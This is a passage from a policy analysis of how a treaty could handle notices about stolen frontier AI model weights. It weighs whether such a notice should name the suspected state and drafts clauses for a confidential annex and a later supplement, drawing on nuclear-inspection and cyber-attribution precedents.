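The argument was tested on thirteen nuclear programmes. *Spotlight* (2014) argues that a government that enforces the rules should keep a violation quiet only if exposure will not change the violator's behaviour and others are likely to respond with violations of their own. A theft of weights might well meet both conditions. Exposure cannot bring back the file, and a state that learned its rival had stolen a frontier model might try to steal one as well.

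However, Carnegie and Carson discuss hiding the violation itself, while a notice that left out the state's name would still announce the theft. Other states would learn that weights are worth stealing and that someone has succeeded. They would not know which rival now has the model, so they would feel less pressure to imitate it.

The main objection to omitting the state's name is that recipients most need to know who now has the model in order to judge the danger. The notice could describe the likely holder as a state, a criminal group or unknown, which would restore part of that information. But calling the holder a state would cast suspicion on every capable state, as Australia's "state-based" wording did in 2020.

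A government under a ban would probably still tell its allies in private whom it suspected, and countries without such friends would not hear.

### A confidential annex

The treaty could recognise that private sharing and regulate it. All parties would receive the technical notice, and the notifying state could send the suspect's name to a few recipients in an annex. A clause might run:

> "The notice shall not identify a suspected State. The notifying State may send Parties of its choice a confidential annex identifying any State that it believes carried out, ordered or sponsored the theft, and shall state in the annex how likely it considers this and its level of confidence. Recipients shall not disclose the annex or its existence without the notifying State's consent."

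Nuclear inspections provide some evidence that confidentiality encourages sharing. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that states often want to reveal intelligence about other states' violations but fear exposing how they got it, and that an international organisation that can keep secrets eases this fear. The study found that once the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. However, the IAEA can inspect a site after a tip, while the recipients of an annex could only prepare for the model's use.

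Naming the suspect in an annex for chosen recipients reduces both the loss from a wrong name (*L*) and the loss from giving any name (*C*). Suppose *L* falls to 3 and *C* to 0.5, while the benefit falls to 3 because fewer countries receive the warning. The threshold is then 58%. In the invented theft, the notifying state could name its suspect in the annex at 72 hours, with an expected gain of only 0.1. The name would still have a 40% chance of being wrong, but few governments would see the mistake.

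The list of recipients has to be short. If each recipient independently has a 98% chance of keeping the secret for six months, the chance that all of them keep it is 90% with five recipients and 36% with fifty.

The weakness of the annex is that the notifying state chooses who gets the warning. It will probably choose its allies, although the thief's next target may be a country with few allies and poor defences. Carnegie and Carson also found that states gained subtle leverage by supplying intelligence to the IAEA. A government with good spies could similarly use annexes to shape what others believed about its rivals. Because the annex is kept secret to protect the source, the accused state would never see the claim or be able to answer it, and a wrong accusation would be harder to correct.

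### A later supplement

A supplement sent to all parties would give the accused state that chance. It would leave the name out of the first notice and allow it once the evidence had improved. The clause could read:

> "Within 180 days of its notice, the notifying State shall send all Parties a supplement. The supplement may identify a State that the notifying State considers at least 80 per cent likely to have carried out, ordered or sponsored the theft. If it does so, it shall specify that State's suspected role, the likelihood, the level of confidence and whether the notifying State has evidence of its own. Twelve months after identifying a State, the notifying State shall confirm, amend or withdraw its judgment. If it abandons any judgment sent in a supplement or annex, it shall inform every recipient within seven days."

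In the thirty invented thefts, this would cut false accusations from twelve to two. The period is long enough for the Exchange accusation, which took 139 days, and the Dutch one, which took 174, but not for Britain's statement on the Olympic attack. A government with strong evidence could send its supplement after a week, and should if naming the state is becoming less useful. The annex could cover the time in between.

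The clause requires a supplement but does not require it to name the suspected state. A government that wants to protect a source can leave the name out without pretending to have no suspect. Recipients will still draw conclusions from the omission, as they would under the permissive rule, but they will have had the technical warning for months by then.

The supplement should contain more than a name. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* recommends that states describe the operation, give evidence for the attribution and explain which rule or norm the operation broke. Fuller disclosure makes the judgment easier for others to check and harder for the accused to deny. The advice concerns public statements, and a government writing to the thief as well as to its victims would have reason to disclose less. Most supplements would also give only one government's judgment. *Re-ordering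 accountability* (2026) identifies only twenty joint public attributions between 2015 and 2025, fewer than two a year.

The duty to correct should make naming the wrong state less harmful. If a prompt correction reduced *L* from 8 to 5, with *B* at 4 and *C* at 1, the threshold for naming would fall from 75% to 67%. But a correction does not always reach everyone who heard the accusation, and some of them may prefer to keep believing it, especially if the accused state is a rival.

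A government may also be reluctant to admit a mistake, and outsiders can rarely prove that it has privately changed its mind. The twelve-month review helps because every accuser must revisit its judgment on a fixed date, so a government can withdraw its judgment as part of the procedure instead of having to admit the error unprompted. If its own investigators had abandoned the judgment, the government would have to lie in writing to every party to confirm it.
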